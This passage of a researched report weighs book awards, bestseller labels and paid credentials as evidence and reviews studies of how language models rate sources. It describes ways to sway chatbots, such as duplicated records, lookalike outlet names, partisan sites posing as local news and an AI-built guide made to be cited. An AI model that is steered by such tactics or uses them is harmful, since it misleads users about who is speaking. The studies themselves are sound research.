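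Entry fees and sticker sales don't show that an award is a vanity award, since well-known prizes have them too. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Books Submission FAQ, Guidelines and Requirements* sets a fee of $75, the point at which the Alliance of Independent Authors considers a fee high. It also lets authors enter their own books, including self-published ones if they are in print. The National Book Awards charged $135 per title in 2025, according to Poets & Writers, although only publishers can enter. Time magazine has reported that publishers must also contribute $1,000 to a promotional campaign if a book becomes a finalist, and buy medallions to put on the covers.

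Some awards are hard to classify. The magazine Kirkus Reviews runs the Kirkus Indie Awards, which cost $199 per category to enter. Only books that already have a Kirkus Indie review, which authors pay for, are eligible. Part of the prize is credit for Kirkus's own services and advertising. But the awards have only eight categories, and Kirkus would damage its standing with librarians and booksellers if it regularly honoured bad books.

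| Award | Entry fee | Categories | Books honoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Book Awards | $135 | 5 | In nonfiction in 2026, 10 of 727 books reached the longlist, for one prize |
| Pulitzer Prizes for books | $75 | 6 | Six prizes of $15,000 |
| Kirkus Indie Awards | $199 | 8 | Six finalists in each category |
| American Legacy Book Awards | $77 | Over 100 | More than 400 winners and finalists |
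| Garden's award | $99 | 17 | 97 finalists and 45 winners out of 129 books |

The number of books an award honours is a much better guide to its selectivity than the fees in the table would be. Literary Hub's *Here's the longlist for the 2026 National Book Award for Nonfiction* (2026) reports 727 submissions, so a book's average chance of reaching the longlist was about 1.4%. Its average chance of winning was about one in 700, compared with better than one in three for Garden's award.

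Writer Beware recommends looking for several warning signs together: unsolicited invitations, high fees, dozens of categories, unnamed judges, prizes that cost the organiser almost nothing, and further things to buy. It advises authors to think very carefully about entering if an award has more than four of the six. For a reader who wants to know what an award is worth as evidence, these features of a selective prize matter most:

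- The judges honour a small share of the books, and each winner has beaten real competitors.
- The organiser names the judges, or at least explains who reads the books and how they choose.
- Naming more winners would earn the organiser little or no extra money.
- Winners receive something valuable, and do not have to buy their own trophies.
- Publishers, booksellers or specialists who have no stake in the award take it seriously.

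An award can fail one of these tests for a good reason. Some organisers keep judges' names private to protect them from harassment. The Alliance of Independent Authors gives a passing grade to the Foreword INDIES, which have unnamed judges, 56 categories and an $89 fee but disclose their judging process. It fails the Independent Publisher Book Awards, noting that the organisers admit on their website that judges may not read the books. The Alliance's ratings also need some caution, because it reserves its highest grade for its own partner members, although it vets them first.

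At the other extreme, the National Book Critics Circle charges nothing and takes no official submissions, so it has no financial interest in entries. Its board members draw up their own reading lists and vote, so books they never notice have little chance.

### Awards without a contest

Some organisations sell awards to people who never entered anything. Writer Beware's *Beware of Fake Awards* describes the Small Business Commerce Association, which told thousands of businesses that they had won and offered to sell them plaques and trophies. One recipient was given an award for a hair salon but had never owned one. A representative replied that accepting the award was free and the paid package was optional.

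Outskirts Press, a company that charges authors to publish their books, announced one of these awards in a press release. A comment that appears to come from Outskirts later thanked Writer Beware for the information, so the company may have believed the award was genuine. So while there may be reason to ignore an author's worthless award, it isn't strong evidence that the author is dishonest.

The novelist Larry Bergeron received a similar offer in 2025. In an article for WritersWeekly, he says that the International Impact Book Awards congratulated him on winning although he had never submitted a book. A certificate cost $79, and one ticket to the gala cost almost $4,000. This is one author's account, but the email he reproduces contains no specific details about his book.

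Fraudsters also use the names of real awards. Writer Beware's *Alert* (2024) describes emails that appeared to come from the Alliance of Independent Authors. The emails invited authors to enter the Best Indie Book Award, a real contest, through a link and said the fee was already covered. The Alliance confirmed that it had not sent them.

AI has made these approaches harder to recognise, because senders who haven't read the book can now write as if they had. In its review of 2025, Writer Beware reported that personalised marketing scams with AI-generated plot details had appeared in late spring and early summer, and had grown faster than any other scam it had seen. *How to Identify & Avoid Author Scams* (Buikema, 2026) describes invitations from supposed book clubs that praise an author's work at length before asking for a "spotlight fee". A colleague of Buikema's found that the praise came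 entirely from the book's sales page and reviews. Buikema also repeats a warning about an "Obsidian Laureate Award" that asks for a processing fee, but she found the warning through a social media search, so the evidence for that scam is weak.

Publishers and writers' organisations have issued similar warnings. In July, Stamper-Halpin (2026), in *Spotting and Blocking Fraudulent Author "Opportunities"*, warned Penguin Random House's authors about fake radio interviews, guaranteed reviews and packages that promise to make a book a bestseller. *What Authors Can Do about Book Publishing Scams*, from the American Society of Journalists and Authors (ASJA), describes copies of publishers' websites with AI-generated portraits of editors who don't exist. Government agencies have been less prominent, although the California case shows that a complaint to one can work.

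### What "bestseller" can mean

The most coveted bestseller label in the United States comes from *The New York Times*, and nobody outside the newspaper knows exactly how it ranks books. Horowitz-Ghazi (2026) reported for NPR in *Here's how the NYT crafts bestseller lists* that the newspaper surveys tens of thousands of shops every week but keeps their identities secret. According to an *Esquire* article excerpted by beSpacific, the newspaper says secrecy protects booksellers from pressure and makes the list harder to manipulate. That defence is reasonable, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking a book's place on the list.

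In 1983 the novelist William Peter Blatty sued the *Times* for leaving *Legion* off its bestseller list, arguing that the book's sales had earned it a place. He lost after the newspaper argued that the list was editorial content, not a mathematically objective count, and that the constitutional right to free speech protected it.

The list also measures sales in a single week. A book has usually needed between 1,000 and 100,000 sales that week to appear, depending on the season and the competition. A large launch campaign can therefore get a book onto the list immediately, but steady sales over ten years may never do so. Laura McGrath, who teaches the history of bestsellers at Temple University, told Horowitz-Ghazi that being on the list increases sales further.

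Authors have tried to influence the *New York Times* bestseller list for decades. Jacqueline Susann worked out which shops reported their sales to the *Times*, then bought copies of her 1966 novel *Valley of the Dolls* from them and sent her readers there. The novel reached number one. More recent campaigns rely on bulk purchases. McGrath says a politician might ask a political fund to buy the copies, a minister might ask a church, and a business author might hire a firm.

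*The Discipline of Market Leaders*, a business book published in 1995, reached the *New York Times* bestseller list after its authors hired a firm to buy large numbers of copies. The case exposed this method, and that year the newspaper began printing a dagger beside books with bulk sales. The dagger helps people who look at the list, but "*New York Times* bestseller" can appear without it in the author's biography and on the cover sticker, where a chatbot is most likely to encounter the claim.

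The newspaper's checks can still fail. In 2017 *Handbook for Mortals*, a novel by Lani Sarem, debuted at number one on the young adult hardcover list. *Gaming the New York Times Bestseller List* describes the publishing world's surprise. Other authors and booksellers soon gathered evidence of suspicious bulk orders, and the *Times* removed the book within a day. Patrick Healy, the editor who oversees the list, told Horowitz-Ghazi that his colleagues know about such attempts and look for them in the confidential sales reports. They probably stop many campaigns, but nobody can count the ones they miss.

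A campaign to get a book onto a major bestseller list costs at least $25,000 and doesn't always work, according to *"Impressive" credentials that authors secretly pay for*, an article on Josh Bernoff's blog about business writing. The article suggests being suspicious of any book that spent only one week on a list. This rule would catch many books that bought their place, but also many that earned it, since sales often peak when a book comes out and the author's existing fans buy it.

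An Amazon bestseller label can be far cheaper. Amazon ranks books within thousands of narrow categories and updates the rankings hourly, so a few sales at a quiet time can put a book at the top of one. Brent Underwood, a book marketer, demonstrated this in the *Observer* in 2016. He photographed his foot, uploaded the picture as a book called *Putting My Foot Down*, and placed it in categories including one on freemasonry and secret societies. Within hours, the book had sold three copies, two of them to Underwood, and had Amazon's orange "#1 Best Seller" banner.

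His book could truthfully be called "bestselling", just like a novel that had sold 100,000 copies in a week. The label therefore means almost nothing to a reader who doesn't know the list, the category and the date.

### Blurbs, interviews and shop tables

Authors rarely pay for blurbs, the short endorsements on a book's cover. The article on Bernoff's blog says its author has never heard of anyone paying cash for one, though writers sometimes trade praise for each other's books. In the 1980s the satirical magazine *Spy* ran a regular column of writers who had praised each other. Sean Manning, who runs Simon & Schuster's main imprint, announced in January 2025 that his authors would no longer have to collect blurbs. He argued that the exchange of favours often rewards connections over talent.

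A blurb can still be informative if a specialist has read the book carefully and would be embarrassed to have praised a bad one. But the publisher chooses whom to ask and which words to print, so readers never see the refusals. Six endorsements could come from six of the author's friends, or from the only six people who agreed out of sixty asked. Forewords are even harder to judge, because some are favours from friends and others cost the author a few thousand dollars, and a reader can't tell which from the cover.

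Paid interviews can resemble vanity awards. Writer Beware's *When an Interview Isn't Exactly What It Seems* describes how *Reader's House*, a London magazine, invites authors to a free interview. The interview is real, with questions specific to the author. After the author answers them, the magazine offers to print the interview if the author buys copies or a package costing $150, $390 or $490. The $490 package includes sending a press release to 4,000 media outlets. Some authors in the print edition also receive an "Editor's Choice Award of Literary Excellence".

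In one email, the magazine describes its print edition as "designed for authors rather than readers". Its founder told Writer Beware that it had featured more than 3,000 authors and that selling copies to them covered its costs. Another reply, apparently from the company, said that the magazine features outstanding authors free of charge and fills the remaining pages with authors who buy its services or order copies. A reader would struggle to tell the two groups apart. A chatbot would have the same trouble with an author's biography that mentions an interview in a London literary magazine and an award for excellence, since both may have come from one purchase.

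Publishers can also buy prominent placement in some bookshops, so a book's position on a table may not reflect a bookseller's judgement. According to the article on Bernoff's blog, every place in an airport bookshop is paid for, at a cost of tens of thousands of dollars, and publishers pay to have books stacked on tables in chains such as Barnes & Noble. However, James Daunt, who took over Barnes & Noble in 2019, stopped accepting such payments and let local staff choose what to display.

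### How well honest juries judge quality

Even when nobody pays to win, a prize is only as informative as its judges are reliable. Robert Hodgson, a retired professor and winemaker, tested judges' consistency at the California State Fair's major wine competition. From 2005 to 2008, he had each panel taste about 30 wines blind, including three glasses from the same bottle. Only about 10% of the judges consistently put the three identical samples in the same medal group. Another 10% or so gave one of them a bronze and another a gold.

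Hodgson then compared 13 American competitions in a 2009 paper. Of the 2,440 wines entered in more than three of them, 47% won at least one gold medal, but 84% of these gold medallists won no award in at least one other competition. He found that winning gold at one competition did not make a wine more likely to win gold at another, which suggests that the medals were largely due to chance.

The judges had no financial interest in who won, so this is a different fault from the one in vanity awards. The effect on a reader can be similar, though, because producers who enter enough competitions will probably have a gold medal to display. Book juries may well be more consistent, since they have months to read and argue, while wine judges taste dozens of samples in a day. Still, even when an award is honest, a different jury might have chosen another winner.

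*The Paradox of Publicity* (Balázs Kovács and Amanda Sharkey, 2014) analyzes 38,817 reader reviews from the book-rating website Goodreads. The reviews cover 64 books that either won a major prize between 2007 and 2011 or were shortlisted without winning. After the announcements, the winners attracted more readers, but their average ratings fell further than those of the other shortlisted books.

The ratings fell even though the books hadn't changed. Kovács and Sharkey suggest that a prize attracts people who wouldn't normally choose that kind of book and are more likely to dislike it, and that some readers react against popularity. The study therefore gives little evidence about whether the juries chose well. It does show that ratings are not an independent check on a prize, because the prize changes who rates the book.

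In *Awards, Success and Aesthetic Quality in the Arts* (2003), the economist Victor Ginsburgh examined whether the Academy Awards, the Booker Prize for novels and the Queen Elisabeth Competition for musicians predict lasting esteem, using measures such as later lists of the best films. He concluded that awards often bring commercial success but poorly predict which works people will still admire decades later.

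The piano contest in Brussels gives the clearest evidence that a prize can create success as well as recognise it. Its 12 finalists play in an order decided by lot, two each evening. Ginsburgh and Jan van Ours found that pianists who played later in the week tended to rank higher. Those who ranked higher then had more successful careers, even when their ranking was partly due to a lucky draw. A prizewinner's later fame is therefore weak evidence that the jury was right.

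These studies concern the taste of wine, readers' enjoyment and artistic reputation rather than factual reliability, so we can't use them to determine what likelihood ratio a nonfiction prize deserves. Some prizes mention accuracy in their rules. The Pulitzer criteria for history, biography and general nonfiction, for example, specify "appropriately documented" books, but a jury that values documentation can still miss serious errors.

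In 2001 the Bancroft Prize, one of the highest honours for books on American history, went to Michael Bellesiles for *Arming America*. He argued that guns had been uncommon in early America, based partly on counts of guns in probate records, which list dead people's property. Other historians checked the records and could not reproduce his figures. An investigation commissioned by his university found serious failings in his research, and Columbia University withdrew the prize in 2002.

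One case can't show how often this happens, but it is easy to see why a jury might miss such errors. Bellesiles's critics had to spend months in the archives on one book. The National Book Foundation's *Submissions Open for the 2026 National Book Awards* lists 25 judges for five categories. If each category has five judges, those for nonfiction would have had about 145 books each in 2026, even if they had divided the books so that only one judge looked at each.

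## Popularity and well-known names

The simplest way to learn how a language model judges a source is to ask it for a rating. Ratings may not reliably predict which source the model will favor when two disagree, so researchers have also designed experiments that make it choose.

### Asking models to rate news sites

In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2023) collected models' ratings of thousands of news websites. They released the first version in April 2023 and the final version in February 2025. The final version covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, including GPT-4o and three sizes of Llama 3.1.

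Each model received only a web address, such as reuters.com, and had to rate the site's credibility from 0 to 1, or answer −1 if it had no information about the site. The models received no articles, so their ratings could come only from training. GPT-4o gave Reuters a 1 and explained that the agency was well established, widely respected and known for accurate reporting. Only the last reason directly concerns reliability. The other eight models all gave Reuters more than 0.9, with similar explanations.

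Yang and Menczer compared the models' ratings with those of human experts, using a list of 7,523 sites that combines six earlier sets of ratings. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two raters put the sites in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. On the 3,077 sites that all nine models rated, the average correlation was 0.79 between two models but only 0.50 between a model and the experts.

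The models therefore agreed with one another much more than with people who had examined the sites. Yang and Menczer suspect that the models summarise descriptions of each site from their training text, much of which they probably share. If so, the same answer about a newspaper from three chatbots is weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be.

Every model rated a smaller share of sites as popularity fell. Within each company's range, the larger models more often declined to rate a site, while the smaller ones made more mistakes. Yang and Menczer checked the answers for 200 sites by hand and found that some models had confused one organisation with another. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's.

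Among the sites that a model did rate, its ratings weren't clearly closer to the experts' for the more popular ones. A model may have learned that a newspaper is famous without learning how often it makes mistakes.

The ratings also had a political lean. Yang and Menczer studied 2,683 sites for which earlier researchers had measured whether Democrats or Republicans shared them more on Twitter. The experts had given left-leaning sites higher ratings on average, so Yang and Menczer subtracted the experts' rating of each site from each model's rating. Seven of the nine models still favoured left-leaning sites. All nine favoured right-leaning sites when instructed to answer as a Republican. These results depend on the experts being unbiased, which Yang and Menczer acknowledge they can't guarantee.

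In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) found closer agreement with experts on a simpler task. They gave six models the text of 2,286 English-language news homepages and asked whether each outlet was reliable or unreliable. They compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose analysts assess news sites on criteria such as accuracy, corrections and ownership.

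The models correctly labelled between 85% and 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard considers unreliable, but had more trouble with those it considers reliable. Llama 4 Maverick rejected 35% of the reliable outlets and GPT-4o mini rejected 32%. The models were most likely to make this mistake with right-leaning outlets. Loru and colleagues think the cause is probably overlap in the training text between right-wing vocabulary and misinformation, rather than a partisan preference.

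Llama 4 Maverick accepted 65% of the reliable outlets and between 3% and 15% of the unreliable ones, so its approval was roughly 4 to 22 times as common for reliable outlets as for unreliable ones. Its disapproval was less than three times as common for unreliable outlets as for reliable ones. For someone using this model to check news sites, its approval is therefore stronger evidence than its disapproval.

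The models did best with clear cases. Loru and colleagues also had ratings from another organisation, Media Bias/Fact Check, for 916 of the outlets, and these ratings include a middle category. The models often matched more than 90% of the ratings at the two extremes. But GPT-4o mini labelled 75% of the medium-credibility outlets unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick labelled 77% unreliable.

Loru and colleagues then gave two models only the web addresses, without the homepages. They scored the answers with F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Without the homepages, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score fell from 0.86 to 0.78 and GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.79 to 0.77.

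Most of the models' success on this task therefore didn't require seeing anything the outlet had published. Loru and colleagues suggest that the models may rely on statistical associations with the outlet's name instead of assessing its content. Relying on names is somewhat reasonable, since a homepage contains little that anyone could use to check its accuracy, and the names clearly carried useful information. But a name is much less informative when the outlet is new or when the name resembles that of a better outlet.

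In a smaller experiment, 50 people in Rome and a program running on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same procedure for judging Italian news sites. They chose five of six criteria, ranked them, looked at the homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. The people and the program nearly always ranked factual accuracy first. The program also consistently put transparency about ownership in its top three, while the people rarely chose it and paid more attention to tone and writing.

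Only 27 sites allowed a direct comparison. The program identified every site that NewsGuard considers unreliable but struggled to recognise the reliable ones, and the people did no better than chance on either. Ranking accuracy first did not involve checking any facts, and Loru and colleagues worry that people will mistake such fluent verdicts for verification.

### Choosing between conflicting records

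Schuster and colleagues tested how language models choose between sources that disagree. They wrote 7,440 pairs of records about 373 fictional people, places, companies and other entities. The two records in each pair differed in a single fact, and the researchers asked 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) which version was correct. For example, a record from the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights might give Sarah Kim's date of birth as October 15, 1986, while a record from a social media user with a random name gives it as August 14, 1987.

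Their measure is the change in the model's answer when the sources appear:

source preference = P(answer A | both sources named) − P(answer A | neither source named)

Suppose a model gives the 1986 date a probability of 55% when neither record has a source, and 80% when the records name the registry and the user as their sources. Its source preference for the registry is then 25 percentage points. Subtracting the 55% removes any bias the model already had, such as a tendency to choose whichever answer comes first. Schuster and colleagues also showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results over the whole set.

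In this invented example, the model's odds on the 1986 date rise from about 1.2:1 to 4:1. This increase would be right if the two names together had a likelihood ratio of about 3.3. The experiment can't show whether they do, because Sarah Kim has no real date of birth. Like Hovland and Weiss's experiment with people, it measures how credible the models find each source, not how reliable the source is.

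The models largely agreed in ranking government agencies first, newspapers second, and private persons and social media users last. Of the 13 models, 11 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Each model's preferences were also internally consistent, so a model that preferred agencies to newspapers and newspapers to private persons also preferred agencies to private persons.

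Schuster and colleagues found that all 13 models also tended to side with the more popular source. They gave some invented newspapers a circulation of 100 to 5,000 and others 25,000 to 600,000. They gave some social media users fewer than 100 followers and others between 1,000 and 999,999. To check that the models weren't just responding to large numbers, they repeated the newspaper test with the word "circulation" replaced by "Article ID", and the preference disappeared.

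Personal details had weaker effects. Most models slightly preferred women, older people and people with academic titles. These models also slightly preferred a newspaper from the same place as the person or thing in the record.

All 13 models gave more weight to a record with any named source than to one marked "No source available", even if the source was a private person or a random username. For Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, having a source at all mattered much more than which source it was. It preferred a government agency's record by an average of 29.6 points over one with no source, but by only 3.4 points over one from a social media user.

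However, the words "No source available" may have acted as a warning. When Schuster and colleagues instead gave one record no source line, almost all the models still favoured institutions, but less strongly, and naming an individual had mixed effects. This version is probably the better guide to awards, since a book that has won nothing isn't labelled as such.

When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered" to a choice between two equally plausible records, seven of the 13 models gave it an average probability of less than 4%, whether or not the records named their sources. Qwen2.5-32B gave it the highest probability without source names, 59.4%, but this fell to 45.8% when they appeared. The ranking of source types stayed the same for 11 of the 13 models, so it didn't arise only because the models had been forced to choose.

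### The effect of repetition

Schuster and colleagues then compared government agencies, the type of source that models trusted most, with social media users, one of the types they trusted least. An agency gave one version of a fact, and users gave the other in one of three arrangements. The gap in this table is how much each arrangement changed the average source preference from the baseline of one agency against one user.

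| Records set against the government agency's record | Average gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two identical records, from two different users | 33.90 |
| One record, with both users named in its heading | 6.17 |
| Two identical records, both from the same user | 30.04 |

In the first and third arrangements, all the models switched to the social media version. In the second, they stayed with the government agency.

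The models responded far more to the number of copies than to the number of people. With two copies on the page, naming a second user instead of repeating the first added only about 4 points. Yet the second copy could add evidence only if it came from a different person who had looked into Sarah Kim's birthday separately. A repeat of the same person's record has a likelihood ratio of 1.

Most models even preferred an unattributed record that appeared twice to an attributed record that appeared once. Schuster and colleagues compare this to the illusory truth effect, in which people find a statement more believable because they have seen it before. Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition reduced the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking.

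If 20 media outlets print the press release from a *Reader's House* package unchanged, a chatbot's search may return several copies of the claim that a book won a prestigious award. The experiment suggests that the extra copies would make the claim more persuasive, although nobody seems to have tested this with an award. Removing exact duplicates would have solved the problem in the experiment, but Schuster and colleagues note that real search results rarely repeat information so exactly.

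### The same article under different names

Invented sources can't show how models treat *The New York Times* or *Nature*. Khan and colleagues tested 12 models with real source names. The models included GPT-4.1-Mini and smaller models from Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Alibaba's Qwen team and DeepSeek. In the main experiments, a model compared two news stories, research papers or product listings with the same meaning but different sources, and had to choose the better one, for example the story with the higher journalistic standards. A model that judged only the content would choose each source about half the time.

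Many of the models clearly preferred some sources to others, especially among news outlets. The larger models had stronger preferences than the smaller ones, and models with strong preferences tended to rank the sources in much the same order.

The models' preferences often fitted the subject, so they had evidently learned more than a general ranking of famous names. When recommending seminar readings, they chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of its comparisons for papers on health and medicine, but only 19% for papers on computer vision. The electronics retailer Best Buy won 97% of its comparisons for electronics and 51% for groceries.

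There were exceptions. *PNAS* and *Nature Human Behaviour*, which publish work from many fields, ranked highly for almost every subject. For computational linguistics papers, the physics and mathematics journal *Symmetry* ranked above WMT, a specialist machine translation conference. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models may have been responding to apparent prestige or may not have known the specialist venues well.

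A source could also lose its advantage when it appeared under a different one of its names. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when it saw the full name, but only 53% when it saw the account name @apfactcheck. Khan and colleagues point out that someone could exploit such gaps by creating deceptive names. Chatbots have already made the opposite mistake of giving an imitator the standing of the original. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) describes a NewsGuard report in which chatbots sometimes confused long-established publications with Russian propaganda sites that resembled them.

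Khan and colleagues next hid the names and showed only credentials. The models were most consistent about a journal's h5-index, the citation measure, preferring the higher number. They were much less consistent about follower counts, with some preferring sources with more followers and others preferring sources with fewer. Models also often weighed a news outlet's age differently depending on whether the prompt gave its founding year or the number of years since, although both contain the same information.

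Khan and colleagues call it rational to prefer the source with more followers, the older outlet or the higher index. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model uses the numbers consistently, but it assumes that a higher number means a better source. A large following may reflect entertaining posts, so a model that ignored it would not necessarily be wrong.

The last experiment used real news from AllSides, a website that collects articles on the same event from outlets on the left, in the centre and on the right. For each of 3,855 events, a model read three such articles, chose one and explained why. Khan and colleagues ran the test with the outlets' names hidden, with the names shown, and with the names swapped between articles.

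Showing the outlets' names substantially changed which articles the models chose, and swapping the names changed the choices again. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and still chose articles under those outlets' names when the articles came from right-leaning outlets. Much of the apparent preference for left-leaning articles was therefore a preference for the names. The smaller models in each family chose more evenly. Telling the models not to favour any outlet made little difference and sometimes strengthened the preference.

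### Stated and actual preferences

Both groups also asked the models directly which sources were better and compared the answers with the models' choices. Schuster and colleagues showed a model two source names without any records and asked, for example, which it would rate as more credible. Testing 13 models on 15 pairs of source types or features gave them 195 comparisons.

In 139 cases (71%), the model's stated preference matched its behaviour in direction but was significantly stronger. In 38 (19%), the model had a significant preference in one direction when asked and in the opposite direction when it had to settle a conflict. For example, only Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B sided with younger people over older ones when their records conflicted, but both models rated older people as more credible when asked directly.

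Many of the reversals brought an unusual model into line with the others. Agreement among the 13 models was 0.59 for their behaviour and 0.77 for their direct answers, where 1 means complete agreement. Models therefore appear more alike, and more decided, when asked about credibility than when they act on it.

Khan and colleagues also found that models' direct rankings were more extreme than their choices, though how well the two matched varied widely between models and kinds of source. When asked, GPT-4.1-Mini seemed to favour news sources with fewer followers on X, but in its choices it gave more weight to higher follower counts.

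These results limit what we can conclude from ratings like those that Yang and Menczer collected. A model that rates an outlet 0.9 may not follow it when another outlet contradicts it, particularly if the other outlet's claim appears twice. Similarly, a model could probably explain what is wrong with vanity awards, since Writer Beware and others have written about them at length, but it might still favor a book with such an award when choosing between two health books.

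### Is it sensible to favour known names?

Some of these preferences are desirable. A civil registry exists to record dates of birth, so its record should usually count for more than a stranger's post. A medical journal's editors know more about medicine than about computer vision. Loru and colleagues' test with web addresses suggests that a news outlet's name alone is fairly good evidence of how experts would rate it, so a model that ignored names would lose useful evidence.

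The choice percentages can also make a mild preference look extreme. If two papers are otherwise identical, a model with even a slight reason to prefer one journal can reasonably choose it every time. The 96% for the *New England Journal of Medicine* therefore doesn't show that the model was 96% sure of anything, or that it trusted the journal too much.

Neither group of researchers argues that models should treat all sources alike. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether the preferences are desirable, since they could help users find good sources or hide good but unknown ones. Schuster and colleagues think trust in institutions is generally good, but add that lobbyists can capture institutions and that people from marginalised groups are sometimes more credible than the official view.

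The inconsistencies are harder to defend. "Founded in 1926" and "100 years old" describe the same age, so both descriptions must have the same likelihood ratio. If a model gives them different weights, at least one weight is wrong, even if we don't know the right one. The same argument applies to a fact-checker's full name and its account name, if the model can tell that both belong to the same organisation. It applies most clearly to a second copy of the same record.

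The news experiment is less clear. The models could read all three articles, so the outlets' names should have mattered less than if the models had seen only headlines. But reading an article doesn't reveal whether its quotations are accurate or what its reporter left out, and an outlet's record is some evidence about both, so part of the preference may have been justified. If we accept the experts' ratings, Yang and Menczer's comparison suggests that the rest was not, because most of their models favoured left-leaning sites more than those ratings supported.

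These experiments mostly used models from 2024 and 2025. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable and may check claims more often instead of relying on names. But greater capability alone may not remove the preferences. Khan and colleagues found that they were stronger in larger models, and Yang and Menczer found that larger models didn't consistently rate sites more accurately.

### Partisan sites that look like local newspapers

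More recently, NewsGuard's analysts tested chatbots that Americans were using before the November 2026 midterm elections. They published their audit in *POLITICO Magazine* on September 25. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), they asked seven chatbots election questions involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning websites that look like local newspapers but belong to political groups.

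Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of the partisan sites. Only one answer labeled a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source the chatbot named in the text, although links to other sources sometimes followed.

ChatGPT cited the sites in 70.8% of its answers, Copilot and Perplexity each in 54.2%, Claude in 50%, Gemini in 41.7%, Meta AI in 37.5% and Grok in 29.2%. These percentages correspond to 24 answers per chatbot, so Claude was only one answer behind Copilot and Perplexity. The difference between ChatGPT's 17 answers and Grok's 7 is less likely to be due to chance.

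Two of the sites covered the Senate race in Alaska. American Independent Media ran the left-leaning *Alaska Independent*, whose web address was registered only on May 30. One Nation, a group aligned with the Republicans, ran the *Alaska Navigator*. On August 7, the *Juneau Independent*, a local news outlet with no connection to the *Alaska Independent*, reported who was behind both sites. If NewsGuard ran its tests after that, a chatbot might have found out who published them by running another search. Loru and colleagues' program had ranked transparency about ownership among its most important criteria, but the chatbots in the audit almost never gave users this information.

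The names resemble those that Schuster and colleagues invented by combining common American newspaper titles, such as "Herald", with place names. The models trusted these fictional newspapers more than individuals. A name like the *Alaska Independent* could benefit from the same general trust in newspapers and from the slight preference for local ones.

The audit can't show that this happened, because it didn't test the same articles under different names. Small races get little coverage, so the chatbots' searches may have returned few alternatives. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the left-leaning networks had published much more often, which suggests that the supply of articles is part of the explanation. The questions also involved these particular sites, so partisan sites probably appear in a smaller share of election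 answers overall. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem, since it charges $4.95 a month for a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

A separate NPR investigation, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026), found similar behaviour with other sites. ChatGPT used sites posing as local news in its answers about important House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) gives further details. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, about half of those NPR tested. Asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, it put the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the *Kalamazoo Beacon*. The site described itself as reporting on Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan, but all 16 stories it had published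 were about McCann. NPR couldn't find out who ran it.

The difference between ChatGPT and Google's products suggests that a company can reduce the problem through its search system or its model. Someone who looked at the *Beacon*'s list of stories would have noticed what was wrong within about a minute, but a chatbot that retrieves a single article may never see the list.

Chatbots can cite an unknown site even if it doesn't look like a newspaper. In *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, Werdmuller (2026) quotes tests by *The Washington Post* of the Ballot Brief, an election guide that one man built with AI to influence chatbots. ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its answers about the election and Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on established voter guides from nonprofits, but in the second round of tests it often linked to the Ballot Brief as well. A preference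 for established names evidently didn't stop chatbots from citing the Ballot Brief, perhaps because its pages matched the questions more closely.

Chatbots can still handle propaganda better than ordinary search engines. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test with NewsGuard that compared the two. NPR counted a chatbot as failing if, for instance, it repeated a false story as true, and a search engine as failing if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. The chatbots failed less often, even though the rate at which they cited state-controlled and state-aligned media was mostly about the same as in the search results.

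## Awards, badges and scholarly rank

No published experiment seems to compare a bought award with a selective prize, for books or anything else. The closest tests add an award, a badge or a better publication record to a product, restaurant or research paper and measure how much more often models choose it.

### Restaurants with invented awards

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market for AI agents, models that can take actions such as searching and paying. Some agents represented customers and others restaurants. Each customer wanted particular dishes and amenities, such as live music, and their agent had to find a restaurant that offered all of them at the lowest price.

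Bansal and colleagues then put false credentials into restaurant descriptions. In one, they claimed that the restaurant had been featured in the Michelin Guide, nominated for a James Beard Award (a leading American food prize), certified organic and given a top hygiene rating. Because this description combined awards with other credentials, the test doesn't isolate the effect of the awards. In another, they claimed that the restaurant had 50,000 satisfied customers and first place in the city.

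These claims had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and little effect on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two smaller open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, sent more payments to restaurants that used either kind of claim.

The stronger models' resistance is reassuring, but it may be a poor guide to how they would treat a book prize. Customers in this market benefited only from the right dishes, the right amenities and a low price, so a good agent should have ignored even a genuine Michelin listing. The experiment also included no real awards. We therefore can't tell whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated these particular claims as unreliable or gives awards no weight at all, which would be a mistake wherever an award is informative.

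The agents also accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, which left less room for descriptions to matter.

### An endorsement and a paid advertisement

The closest thing to a comparison of earned and paid labels is a study of online shopping. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* describes a mock shop that showed a model eight products at a time. The products were based on real Amazon listings for items such as toothpaste and office lamps. The researchers randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and review counts. They also randomly gave some products an "Overall Pick" badge, which signals the shop's endorsement, and others a "Sponsored" label, which signals that the seller paid for placement.

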